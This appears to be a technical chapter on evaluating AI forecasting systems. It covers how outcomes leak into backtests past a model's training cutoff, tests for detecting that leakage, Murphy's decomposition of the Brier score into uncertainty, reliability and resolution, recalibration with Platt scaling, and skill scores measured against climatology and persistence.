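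Asking only about events after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data are supposed to end, may not keep outcomes out of the test, because developers publish these dates to warn users that answers may be out of date. Some publish none, and Wang and colleagues found no stated cutoff for five of their eight models. A stated date may also cover only the main stage of training, while later stages use newer data, such as users' ratings of answers. When Paleka, Goel and colleagues told a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 that its cutoff was November, it gave the right date for a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that month. It may have guessed, since in October the press was already discussing a visit. FutureSearch reports that it has never seen later training leak outcomes in its own tests.

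Events after the cutoff are scarce, but using older ones and telling the model to ignore what it learned later works only partly. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* with nine models and 477 Metaculus questions, of which 201 had resolved before any of the models' cutoffs and 276 after all of them. They told the models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. If the models could do that, they would forecast both groups about equally well, but the instruction closed only 48% of the gap in Brier score between the groups. The share closed ranged from 33% on politics and geopolitics to 91% on business questions.

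The newer questions were not much harder. Metaculus users' forecasts from the first two weeks of each question had a Brier score of 0.232 on the older group and 0.243 on the newer one.

Reading the model's reasoning doesn't reveal the problem. When Li, Wang and colleagues asked models for step-by-step explanations, at least about 98% of the explanations didn't mention later facts, yet the gap remained. It was larger for models trained to reason at length (0.097) than for the others (0.067), even though the reasoning models mentioned later facts slightly less often.

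Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ExAnte*, found that leaks are most common when an event falls soon after the date the model is told to assume, as it does in many backtest questions. They asked models for the exact dates of about 300 unforeseeable events, such as the grounding of the cruise ship Costa Concordia in 2012, while telling them that it was still a week, a month or a year earlier, so any right answer was a leak. Although the models were explicitly told to ignore later information, GPT-4o gave the right date 38% of the time at one week, 9.5% at a month and 3.5% at a year. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave it 98%, 94% and 72% of the time. These models are old now, and newer ones may follow the instruction better, but the larger gap that Li, Wang and colleagues found in reasoning models gives reason for doubt.

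Instructions to ignore an outcome can also distort forecasts in the other direction. In another *ExAnte* task, models had to predict share prices a year ahead. The instruction cut the share of GPT-4o's answers within 3% of the real price from 87% to 7%, but its answers also ended up nearly seven times as far from human analysts' forecasts as before. A model told to ignore an outcome does not forecast as it would have if the outcome had been absent from its training data. *TEMPO* (2026) proposes training models to use only information from before a given date, instead of instructing them to, but an evaluator who retrains a model is no longer testing the one its developer released.

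Even a faint memory can spoil a score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, suppose that a model would honestly forecast $h$, and that memory pulls its forecast a fraction $w$ of the way towards the outcome $x$. The forecast $p$ then scores

$$(p-x)^2 = (1-w)^2(h-x)^2.$$

If memory moves a forecast halfway to the actual outcome, the penalty falls to a quarter of what it was. For an event that happened, a forecast of 60% made without any memory of the event has a penalty of 0.16. If a vague memory raises the forecast to 80%, the penalty falls to 0.04. This reduction is three quarters of what perfect recall would give, yet a forecast of 80% looks normal.

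Zhang and Stadie also deliberately leaked outcomes into training data. They trained one copy of a model on text that included news-style documents stating the outcomes of forecasting questions, and a second copy on the same text with those outcomes removed. A single document about a question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. The gain was largest on the questions where the second copy's forecasts were most wrong.

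### Training on past questions

Some developers now train models on forecasting questions with known outcomes, which creates a third route for leaks. Paleka, Goel and colleagues give the example of a training set with a question about who will win an election, followed by one about who will win the primaries. Once the model has learned who won the election, it can work out much of the answer about the primaries without any forecasting.

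Training on the questions in date order doesn't fully solve this problem. If the developer sorts them by forecast date, the model learns December's outcome from a question asked in January before it reaches the questions asked in February. If the developer sorts them by outcome date, the model reaches that January question after learning outcomes up to November, so it practises forecasting a few weeks ahead instead of eleven months. The rule for a test is simpler, since every question must open after the last outcome used in training. The evaluator usually has to trust the developer about the date of that outcome.

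### What each defence costs

Live questions block all of these routes, but the evaluator has to wait for the outcomes and can ask only about events that are currently pending.

A stored copy of the web avoids the wait. While a question is still open, FutureSearch uses programs to collect everything relevant to it, typically 10,000 to 20,000 pages, and later lets its forecasters search only that collection. A set of about 150 questions required 1.5 million pages, and a second set of 1,500 required 15 million. Someone has to start collecting before the outcome is known, and the question set goes stale for models trained on later text. The ranking of search results can also leak information about the outcome, because FutureSearch's system orders results with today's Google before dropping the pages it has not stored. The Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, is an existing alternative,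 but *TimeWarp* (2026), a test of web-browsing programs, rejects it because it has gaps and limits how fast programs can fetch pages.

*Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) also objects that a frozen collection stops the forecaster from exploring the wider web. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of this restriction. Their archive held about 20 million news pages that an independent project had saved before July 1, 2026, and old versions of 684 Wikipedia articles. They ranked search results by matching words, using nothing from after that date. On the ordinary Brier scale, searching this archive improved GPT-6 Astra's score from 0.209 to 0.180. Adding screened results from the live web brought it to 0.173, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The restriction mattered more for questions about technology, health and culture, perhaps because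 the deciding facts were often on company and regulator websites.

Another defence is to test models whose training ended before the events. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) did this with nine fairly small open models and 216 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. The models could search 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments written before a fixed date for each question. Searching improved the Brier score of eight of the nine models, and the largest relative gain was from 0.234 to 0.179. It worsened forecasts of which song would top the Billboard chart, because the models treated fans' enthusiasm as evidence.

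Few people would now use these models to forecast anything, which is an obvious drawback, but the choice of questions is a bigger problem. The researchers kept only markets where earlier Reddit posts strongly supported the side that later won. Wang and colleagues object that this favours questions that can already be answered from the archive. Any market where the posts strongly supported the wrong side would have been excluded. So the choice of questions let the outcomes into the test, even though neither the models nor the archive contained them.

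A forecaster can use the live web through a filter meant to remove leaks. Wang and colleagues had a language model read each page and withhold it if it contained information from after the forecast date or if its timing was unclear. The model withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages, and the screening cost about $1,200 in total. To check the filter, they had the model review 3,087 pages for 100 questions again with more reasoning. It found later information in only 14 pages that it had let through the first time, though both reviews may have missed the same leaks.

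But a filter also changes the evidence. Suppose an article wrongly predicted that a bill would fail, and its publisher updated it after the bill passed. A forecaster at the time would have read the wrong prediction. In the backtest, the filter removes the page, so the forecaster never sees the misleading evidence and looks better than it should, as Paleka, Goel and colleagues point out. A filter that is given the answer can also make a forecaster look worse than it should, by removing predictions that were correct. According to Wang and colleagues, the filter in *Agentic Time Machine* blocked a legitimate forecast of award nominations, published two days before the announcement, because it matched the outcome. They therefore withheld both the question and the answer from their own filter.

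The easiest defence is to leave a gap between the stated cutoff and the first question. Paleka, Goel and colleagues suggest a few months. Starting from the release date is safer still, since developers rarely change a model's weights after release without giving it a new version number. But for the newest models, this leaves very few events. Claude Opus 5.5 has a stated cutoff of June 2026 and came out in September, so an evaluator working in early December who starts from the release date has about three months of events to ask about. Comparing several models on the same questions means starting from the latest date among them.

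Wang and colleagues left almost no margin against leakage. Their questions date from July 1, and seven of their eight models came out after that. They argue that none of the models knew the outcomes, because the best Brier score without search was only 0.20, against 0.25 for answering 50% every time. But Claude Opus 5.5, which has the latest stated cutoff, got that best score, possibly because of leakage, fresher background knowledge or greater ability.

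### Checks that reveal leakage

An abrupt fall in accuracy at a model's own cutoff date suggests that the model remembered earlier outcomes, rather than that later questions were harder. Li, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's Brier score worsened by about 0.13 at its September 2024 cutoff, and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 0.17 at its January 2025 cutoff. If the questions had become harder, both models would have got worse at the same time. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, between the two cutoffs, DeepSeek had the better score, 0.136 against 0.204 for GPT-5.1, although GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions that neither could have seen. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) measures memory more directly and shows the same pattern, with Llama-3.3-70B's recall of particular companies and periods falling sharply after its December 2023 cutoff.

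Comparing average scores before and after a model's training cutoff is not enough to establish leakage, because scores can worsen over time without it. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on ForecastBench questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no outcome could have been in the training data. Four of the five still did better on the earlier questions than on the later ones, by 0.044 to 0.061 relative to the crowd's Brier score, which an auditor would normally read as leakage. The likely reason is that a model's knowledge of the world is more out of date one year after its cutoff than one month after.

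A model's knowledge goes stale gradually, but its memory of outcomes should stop at its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie therefore look for an abrupt change in forecasting performance near the cutoff, or subtract the change in a similar model that can't have seen the outcomes. They found one such jump, at GPT-5.5's cutoff in December 2025. Relative to live forecasts by related models, GPT-5.5 scored 0.078 better just before the cutoff than just after it (confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124). However, only 60 of the questions fell before the cutoff, and a comparison with models from other companies gave a smaller jump of 0.034, which could be due to chance.

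Other checks don't depend on the cutoff date. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) uses the accuracy a model loses under strict time limits as a sign of how much of its accuracy came from contamination. An evaluator can also include events that nobody could have predicted. Sarkar and Vafa gave a model biographies of candidates in US House elections decided by margins of 0.5% to 2%, and it picked the winner 70% to 80% of the time. Accuracy that high in such close races is strong evidence that the model had seen the results. Low accuracy would not have ruled out contamination, since the model might remember other events better.

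A model may have seen the outcomes even if a test finds no jump at its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie compared four leading models with models from other companies, and none of the four showed a significant jump at its own cutoff. But the test could reliably detect only jumps of 0.05 to 0.11 or more, and the gaps evaluators argue about between top forecasters are often closer to 0.02.

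## Splitting the Brier score into reliability and resolution

Two forecasters can get the same Brier score on the same questions for different reasons. One may be good at telling likely events from unlikely ones but overstate every probability, while the other states honest probabilities but knows very little. A simple correction to the numbers would help the overconfident forecaster, but only better information would help the ignorant one. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to tell these cases apart by splitting the score into three components:

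$$\text{Brier score} = \text{uncertainty} + \text{reliability} - \text{resolution}$$

The uncertainty component depends only on the questions and is largest when half of the events happen. The reliability component measures the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so despite its name, a smaller value means a more reliable forecaster. The resolution component measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that do not. It has a minus sign because larger values are better.

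### Deriving the three components

Sort the forecasts into groups by stated probability. Group $k$ has $n_k$ questions, all with the forecast $p_k$, and the event happened in a share $o_k$ of them. There are $N$ questions in all, and their base rate is $\bar{o}$. The average squared error within a group is

$$(p_k - o_k)^2 + o_k(1-o_k).$$

The algebra is the same as in the proof that forecasters minimize their expected Brier score by reporting their true beliefs, with the observed frequency in place of the forecaster's belief. The term $(p_k-o_k)^2$, averaged over all the questions, is the reliability component. The term $o_k(1-o_k)$ is the error that would remain if the forecaster had stated the group's observed frequency.

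That remaining error can be split again, because the variance of all the outcomes equals the average variance within the groups plus the variance between them:

$$\bar{o}(1-\bar{o}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k\, o_k(1-o_k) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (o_k-\bar{o})^2.$$

Solving this for the within-group part and substituting it gives Murphy's formula:

$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (p_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (o_k-\bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}}$$

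Suppose that a forecaster answers 100 questions using only three probabilities, and that 20 of the events happen:

| Stated probability | Questions | Events | Observed frequency | Adds to reliability | Adds to resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 3 | 5% | 0 | 0.0135 |
| 30% | 25 | 5 | 20% | 0.0025 | 0 |
| 70% | 15 | 12 | 80% | 0.0015 | 0.0540 |
| All | 100 | 20 | 20% | 0.0040 | 0.0675 |

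The uncertainty component is $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$, so the Brier score is $0.16 + 0.004 - 0.0675 = 0.0965$. Averaging the 100 squared errors directly gives the same number. The 15 forecasts of 70% contribute four fifths of the resolution component. The 25 forecasts of 30% contribute nothing to it, because those events happened as often as events in the whole set.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives an easier way to read these numbers. Each stated probability is replaced with the frequency observed in its group, so 30% becomes 20% and 70% becomes 80%. This improves the Brier score from 0.0965 to 0.0925, and the difference of 0.004 is the reliability component. Someone who answered 20% to everything would have scored 0.16, and the difference between 0.16 and 0.0925 is the resolution component.

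The resolution component depends only on how the forecaster sorts the questions into groups, not on the probability given to each group. If our forecaster had said 95%, 70% and 30% instead of 5%, 30% and 70%, the resolution component would still be 0.0675. The reliability component would be 0.586 and the Brier score a very poor 0.68, but anyone who noticed the pattern could reverse the forecasts and get good ones.

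When two forecasters answer the same questions, the uncertainty component is the same for both and cancels out of the difference between their Brier scores. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use this to explain how a forecaster can beat a market price. The forecaster needs a larger resolution component than the market, a smaller reliability component, or some mix of the two. If the price is already well calibrated, there is little to gain on reliability, so the forecaster has to be better than the traders at separating events that will happen from those that won't.

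The components are much harder to compare across different sets of questions. A rain forecast always concerns rain, but someone writing a forecasting question can ask whether a candidate will win or whether she will lose. According to *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, the usual decompositions cannot handle such differences in labelling. Suppose someone reworded half of the questions in each group in the example above to ask about the opposite event, and the forecaster's answers changed to match. The Brier score would stay at 0.0965, but the base rate would move to 50%, the uncertainty component would rise to 0.25, and the resolution component would more than double to about 0.16, although the forecasts would be no more informative than before.

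Bröcker (2009), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, shows that every strictly proper score splits into uncertainty, reliability and resolution, as the Brier score does. For the logarithmic score, with its sign flipped so that lower is better, the example gives $0.500 + 0.010 - 0.181 = 0.330$ (rounded).

### The reliability diagram

Forecasters usually check calibration with a reliability diagram, which plots the stated probability on the horizontal axis, from 0% to 100%, and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. A diagonal line marks perfect calibration. In the example, the 5% forecasts lie on the diagonal. The 30% forecasts lie below it, at 20%, because those events happened less often than forecast. The 70% forecasts lie above it, at 80%.

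A line through these points is steeper than the diagonal, which shows that the forecaster hedges by keeping probabilities too close to the middle. An overconfident forecaster's line is flatter than the diagonal. For example, events given 10% might happen 25% of the time, and events given 90% only 75% of the time. If all the points lie below the diagonal, the forecaster's probabilities are too high at every level.

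A horizontal line at the base rate lets readers see both components on the diagram. Reliability is the average squared vertical distance from the points to the diagonal, and resolution is the average squared vertical distance to the horizontal line. Both averages weight each point by its number of forecasts. Most diagrams therefore include a small bar chart of the number of forecasts at each point. A diagram without one can mislead, because a point far from the diagonal may represent only three questions.

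### Why calibration is a poor goal on its own

A constant forecast of the base rate is calibrated but uninformative. Paleka, Goel and colleagues show that aiming for calibration can even penalize useful forecasts. For example, if 100 cardinals are electing one of themselves pope, a forecaster who gives each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, because one in a hundred of those events happens. Another forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. This forecaster looks badly calibrated, because 20% of the events given 10% happen and none of those given 0.5% do.

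The Brier score prefers the forecaster who named front-runners, and the decomposition shows why:

| | Uncertainty | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for everyone | 0.0099 | 0 | 0 | 0.0099 |
| Five front-runners | 0.0099 | 0.0005 | 0.0019 | 0.0085 |

Naming the front-runners worsened reliability by 0.0005 but improved resolution by 0.0019. If an outsider had won, however, the second forecaster would have scored 0.0104, which is worse than 0.0099. On average, the strategy improves the score if the winner has more than about a 28% chance of being among the five.

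The example also shows how little we can learn about calibration from a small group. Only one cardinal can win, so the frequency among the five front-runners has to be 0% or 20%, and could not have been 10% however good the forecast was.

### Small samples make good forecasters look miscalibrated

The same thing happens more mildly in every small group. Suppose the true chance of each event in a group is exactly the stated $p_k$. Among $n_k$ independent questions, the observed frequency still varies around $p_k$ by chance, with a variance of $p_k(1-p_k)/n_k$. The group has a weight of $n_k/N$ in the reliability component, so $n_k$ cancels, and the expected reliability component of a perfectly calibrated forecaster is

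$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_k p_k(1-p_k).$$

With ten groups at 5%, 15%, and so on up to 95%, the sum is 1.675, so the expected reliability component is about 0.017 with 100 questions and 0.0017 with 1,000. The 0.017 comes entirely from chance and is nearly as large as the 0.02 gap between the best language model and superforecasters in autumn 2025.

The figure also depends on how many groups the evaluator divides the forecasts into. With 100 questions, it is about 0.009 for five evenly spaced groups and 0.033 for twenty. An evaluator can therefore make a model look better calibrated by using fewer groups.

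In the worked example, the formula gives a reliability component of 0.0047 for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. The measured component was 0.004, so there is no evidence of miscalibration, even though events given 30% happened 20% of the time.

Chance can inflate the resolution component too. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov simulated a forecaster who gave random probabilities on about 350 questions, and sorted the questions into ten groups. Random forecasts carry no information, so the true resolution component is zero, but the measured one was 0.009. Chance alone would produce about 0.006 on average.

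**Consistency bars.** In *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, Bröcker and Smith (2006) add bars to the diagram that show how far the points could stray by chance. The evaluator assumes that every forecast is right and simulates the outcomes many times, letting each event happen with its stated probability. Each group's bar covers the middle 90% or so of its simulated frequencies. A point inside its bar is consistent with perfect calibration.

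For the 25 forecasts of 30%, a calibrated forecaster would see between 4 and 11 events about 92% of the time, and the example had 5. For the 15 forecasts of 70%, a calibrated forecaster would see between 8 and 13 events about 91% of the time, and the example had 12. Both points are inside their bars, but this is weak evidence of good calibration when the groups are so small. The bar for the second group runs from 53% to 87%, so the point would usually fall inside it even if the events forecast at 70% each had a 60% chance of happening.

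**Bias-corrected components.** Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, estimate the effect of chance and remove it. They show that the usual formulas overestimate the reliability component and underestimate the uncertainty component, while the error in the resolution component can go either way. Their corrected reliability component is

$$\text{reliability} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n_k-1}\,o_k(1-o_k),$$

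where the sum leaves out groups with a single forecast. They subtract the same amount from the resolution component, then add $\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})/(N-1)$ to both the resolution and uncertainty components, so the total doesn't change. In the worked example, the reliability component falls from 0.004 to 0.0001 and the resolution component from 0.0675 to 0.065. Almost all of the apparent miscalibration disappears.

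Ferro and Fricker also prove that no correction can remove the bias entirely. A corrected reliability component can be negative, which makes no sense for a distance. This is hard to avoid because the true value for a perfect forecaster is zero, so an estimate that is about right on average must sometimes fall below zero.

The correction does not reduce the noise in the estimate. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, simulated 100 samples of 250 forecasts each. The forecaster gave the true probability, except that it said 100% when the true probability was 55%. The true reliability component was 0.034. The standard formula overestimated it by 0.003 on average, and the correction changed this average error to about −0.001, which is within the noise of the experiment. But with or without the correction, the estimates varied between samples with a standard deviation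 of 0.012. So even with 250 questions, an evaluator would have learned that this forecaster was miscalibrated but not by how much.

### Letting the data choose the groups

Language models give forecasts such as 0.37 and 0.62, so few questions share the same stated probability, and the evaluator has to group similar forecasts into bins. Murphy's formula is then no longer exact, because the forecasts within a bin differ. When Siegert put ten years of daily temperature forecasts for Dresden into ten bins, the components added up to 0.0875, but the Brier score was 0.0868.

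The diagram's shape also depends on where the bins begin and end, which is the larger problem. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, drew reliability diagrams for 86 daily rain forecasts at Niamey, Niger. The diagrams differed drastically between 9, 10 and 11 bins. One had a sharp spike near 25% that did not appear in the version without fixed bins.

Their alternative, called CORP, needs no choice of bins. It rests on the assumption that events with higher forecasts should not happen less often than events with lower ones, and treats any exception as noise. It works as follows:

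1. Sort the questions by stated probability, and treat each distinct value as its own group.
2. Find a group whose events happened less often than those in the group just below it.
3. Merge the two groups and calculate their joint frequency.
4. Repeat until the frequencies never fall as the stated probability rises.

The groups that remain are the bins, and each group's frequency is the recalibrated forecast for its questions. Here is a small case with six questions:

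| Stated probability | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the event happen? | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Recalibrated forecast | 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 100% | 100% |

The event forecast at 20% happened and the one at 40% did not, so these two merge into a group with a frequency of 50%. The event forecast at 60% did not happen either. Its frequency of 0% is below 50%, so it joins the group, and the group's frequency drops to one in three. After that the frequencies only rise.

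CORP then calculates the components as differences between scores, as Siegert describes. The original forecasts have a Brier score of 0.212 and the recalibrated ones 0.111, so the reliability component, which Dimitriadis and colleagues call miscalibration, is 0.212 − 0.111 = 0.101. A constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25, which is the uncertainty component, so the resolution component, which they call discrimination, is 0.25 − 0.111 = 0.139. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty always equals the Brier score, and neither reliability nor resolution can be negative. If the frequencies already rise from group to group, as in the example with 100 questions, CORP gives the same components as Murphy's formula.

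Even with CORP, six outcomes provide almost no evidence about calibration, so the miscalibration of 0.101 in the six-question case is not as alarming as it sounds. The measure can't be negative, so for a calibrated forecaster chance can only raise it above zero. CORP therefore still needs a check against chance, and Dimitriadis and colleagues simulate consistency bands around the diagonal, much like Bröcker and Smith's bars. Their bands assume independent questions, which is often doubtful for news events.

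For rain at Niamey, their decomposition gives these results:

| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| European weather centre's 52-member model | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 |
| The same, statistically corrected | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Extended climatology | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| Statistical model built from past data | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 |

The European centre's model, one of the best in the world, did worse than a constant forecast of the observed frequency of rain, which would have scored 0.244, the uncertainty component. The model separated wet days from dry ones better than climatology did, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. When it gave a chance of rain between 40% and 81%, it rained 48% of the time, and when it gave between 17% and 38%, it rained 12.5% of the time. This illustrates Bröcker's general proof that a better-informed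 forecaster can get a worse score through poor calibration. The correction removed most of the miscalibration but also some of the discrimination. With only 86 days, the smaller differences in the table could easily be noise.

### Recalibrating language models

If a forecaster's errors follow a pattern, a developer can estimate the pattern from resolved questions and undo it in later forecasts. The usual method for language models is Platt scaling, which adjusts a forecast $p$ to

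$$\hat{p} = \sigma\big(a\,\text{logit}(p) + b\big),$$

where $\text{logit}(p)$ is the logarithm of the odds $p/(1-p)$, and $\sigma$ turns log odds back into a probability. If $a$ is greater than 1, forecasts move away from 50%, which corrects hedging. If $a$ is between 0 and 1 they move towards 50%, which corrects overconfidence. The constant $b$ raises or lowers them all. As long as $a$ is positive, the forecasts stay in the same order, so Platt scaling can repair calibration but can't teach the model which events are more likely.

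In spring 2026 Metaculus reported that it had recalibrated the forecasts of the bots in its tournaments from the first half of 2025. Recalibration improved the average Brier score by 0.016 on binary (yes-or-no) questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions, and both gains were statistically significant. The gain on binary questions came from fitting two numbers and is large compared with the gaps between leading forecasters. Part of the bots' deficit was therefore in how they expressed probabilities rather than in the information behind them.

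In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), Platt scaling improved the Brier scores of four models without special training for the task by 0.077 to 0.102, but those of three trained models by only 0.001 to 0.007. It hardly changed how well any model ranked likely outcomes above unlikely ones. Training had apparently already made a similar correction in the three models. Platt scaling had to be fitted separately in each subject area, on outcomes from that area, so the researchers treat these gains as an upper limit on what a developer could expect on a new kind of question.

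It is less clear whether models hedge or overstate their confidence. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system built from language models, describes models as hedging and treats Platt scaling as a way to make their forecasts more extreme. But *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested leading models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi and found them systematically overconfident, according to the summary in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026).

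Both could be right, because the direction of the error can differ between kinds of question. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that its model tended to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket and underconfident on those from DBnomics, one of the databases behind ForecastBench's dataset questions. In a combined reliability diagram, these opposite errors can cancel, so a model can look well calibrated overall while being miscalibrated on both sources. The researchers therefore added a separate adjustment for each of ForecastBench's nine sources, with a penalty that keeps the adjustments small where there is little data. They caution that they may have overestimated the benefit, because the data used to fit the adjustments could include forecasts on the same question from other dates.

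A correction taken from other work can make forecasts worse. Yuan, Alur and colleagues applied Platt scaling with $a$ fixed at $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7, and no constant. They followed an earlier convention, which assumes that models' probabilities are too close to 50%. Their system's Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542, so evidently its forecasts were not too close to 50% in the way the correction assumed.

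In the worked example, this goes wrong even though the forecaster does hedge. With $a = \sqrt{3}$, forecasts of 30% become 19% and forecasts of 70% become 81%, both close to the observed frequencies. But forecasts of 5%, which matched the observed frequency exactly, become 0.6%. The Brier score still improves, from 0.0965 to 0.0937, while the average logarithmic score worsens from −0.330 to −0.357, because three of the events now given 0.6% happened. An evaluator who looked only at the Brier score would approve the correction, even though it left 60 of the 100 forecasts miscalibrated.

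Recalibration also can't do much for a model with low resolution. Li, Li and Cong asked six models 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions without letting them search for news. On questions that resolved from June 30, 2025 onwards, the uncertainty component was about 0.216, and four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192. Their resolution components were therefore only 0.024 to 0.033 larger than their reliability components. The small model Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.234, so its reliability component was larger than its resolution component. The Claude scores may overstate forecasting skill, because three of the four models have stated or estimated training cutoffs after June 30, 2025, and their training data could have included some of the outcomes.

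An evaluator can report a system's score both before and after recalibration, but has to fit the correction on earlier questions and test it on later ones. Fitting and testing on the same outcomes guarantees an apparent improvement, as the six-question example showed. The evaluator also has to treat any human forecasts in the comparison the same way. Phan and colleagues claimed in 2024 that their system had beaten the human crowd on 177 Metaculus questions, with a Brier score of 0.093 against the crowd's 0.095. But the system scored 0.100 without Platt scaling, and they had not recalibrated the crowd's forecasts.

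## Measuring skill against climatology and other reference forecasts

Because a Brier score depends on how hard the questions are, evaluators compare a forecaster with a reference forecast, one that a skilled forecaster should beat, on the same questions. The usual measure is the Brier skill score:

$$\text{Brier skill score} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier score of the forecaster}}{\text{Brier score of the reference}}$$

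*Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* defines a skill score as the gain in accuracy over a reference forecast, as a proportion of the total possible gain. A perfect forecaster scores 1, one who only matches the reference scores 0, and one who does worse gets a negative score. A score of 0.4 means that the forecaster removed 40% of the reference's error.

The traditional reference is climatology. If the evaluator takes the base rate from the test questions themselves, this reference scores $\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})$, which is the uncertainty component of Murphy's formula. Substituting the formula for the forecaster's score gives

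$$1 - \frac{\text{uncertainty} + \text{reliability} - \text{resolution}}{\text{uncertainty}} = \frac{\text{resolution} - \text{reliability}}{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

A forecaster therefore beats sample climatology only if its resolution component is larger than its reliability component. In the worked example with 100 questions, the skill score is (0.0675 − 0.004)/0.16, or about 0.40. The European weather centre's rain forecasts for Niamey have a skill score of 1 − 0.266/0.244, or −0.09.

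Reports on AI forecasters often use a weaker reference, a constant forecast of 50%, which ignores the fact that most questions resolve No. Bastani and colleagues calculated skill scores against this reference in autumn 2025, finding that superforecasters captured 68% of the possible improvement and GPT-4.5 captured 60%.

### Persistence, and why there is no natural zero

Weather services also use persistence, the forecast that nothing will change. It gives rain a probability of 100% after a wet day and 0% after a dry day, so its Brier score is the share of days on which the weather changes. For an event with base rate $\pi$ and a correlation of $r$ between one day and the next, that share is $2\pi(1-\pi)(1-r)$, while climatology scores $\pi(1-\pi)$. Persistence is the harder reference to beat only if $r$ is above 0.5. An evaluator can improve on both by counting how often it rains after wet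 days and after dry days, and using those two frequencies as the forecasts. This reference scores $\pi(1-\pi)(1-r^2)$.

For questions about the news, persistence means predicting that the status quo will continue. One ForecastBench question asks whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh will still hold a particular world record a month later, and a forecaster can do well on questions like that by always saying yes. Metaculus tells its bots, in their standard prompt, that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. Comparing a bot with persistence shows whether it has learned anything beyond that advice. The comparison doesn't work for some questions, such as whether a share price will rise, because assuming the price will stay where it is doesn't give a sensible probability.

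Jolliffe and Stephenson prove in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that no strictly proper score that averages over separate forecasts can give every uninformed forecaster the same score. Evaluators therefore can't use a shared uninformed score as zero. If an event happens 30% of the time, a strictly proper score must give a better average to someone who always says 30% than to someone who always says 50%, although neither can tell one case from another.

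The same forecasts can therefore show skill against one uninformed reference and none against another. Random numbers between 0 and 1 have an expected Brier score of about 0.333, so the European centre's forecasts for Niamey have a skill of 0.20 against random guessing, even though they are worse than climatology. Jolliffe and Stephenson suggest requiring a forecaster to beat the best of all unskilled forecasts. Under the Brier score, that forecast gives the same probability every time, which may be much too easy to beat when applied across all the questions.

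### The pooling error

Suppose that a test has two groups of equal size, with base rates of 10% and 90%. A forecaster who knows only these rates answers 10% to every question in the first group and 90% to every question in the second. The Brier score is $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$ in each group. The base rate of the whole test is 50%, so pooled climatology scores 0.25, and the skill score is

$$1 - \frac{0.09}{0.25} = 0.64.$$

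Within each group, the forecaster cannot tell which events will happen, so this is less impressive than it looks. Knowing the two rates would help someone who had neither, but anyone could get them from a table with two numbers.

Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, demonstrated the problem with an imaginary planet that has two small islands and completely unpredictable weather. The best possible forecast is each island's own climatology. They simulated 40,000 days per island, with average temperatures of $+\alpha$ on one and $-\alpha$ on the other, and scored forecasts of whether the temperature would be above zero. The forecasts had no relation to the day's weather. When the islands had the same climate, the skill score was about zero, as it should be, but it rose as their climates moved apart. (The case of 10% and 90% corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 1.3.)

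A forecaster who knows only the groups' base rates has an apparent skill equal to the variance of those rates divided by the pooled uncertainty component. In the example, this is 0.16/0.25, or 0.64.

Pooling also makes real differences between forecasters look smaller. Suppose a second forecaster has a Brier score of 0.072 in each group, a fifth lower than the first forecaster's 0.09. Relative to each group's own climatology, the second forecaster has a skill of 0.20 and the first has a skill of 0. Relative to pooled climatology, the second has a skill of 0.71 and the first has a skill of 0.64.

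Hamill and Juras offer several remedies:

- **Use each group's own base rate in the reference.** The reference then scores 0.09 in the example, and the forecaster who knows only the rates gets a skill of zero.
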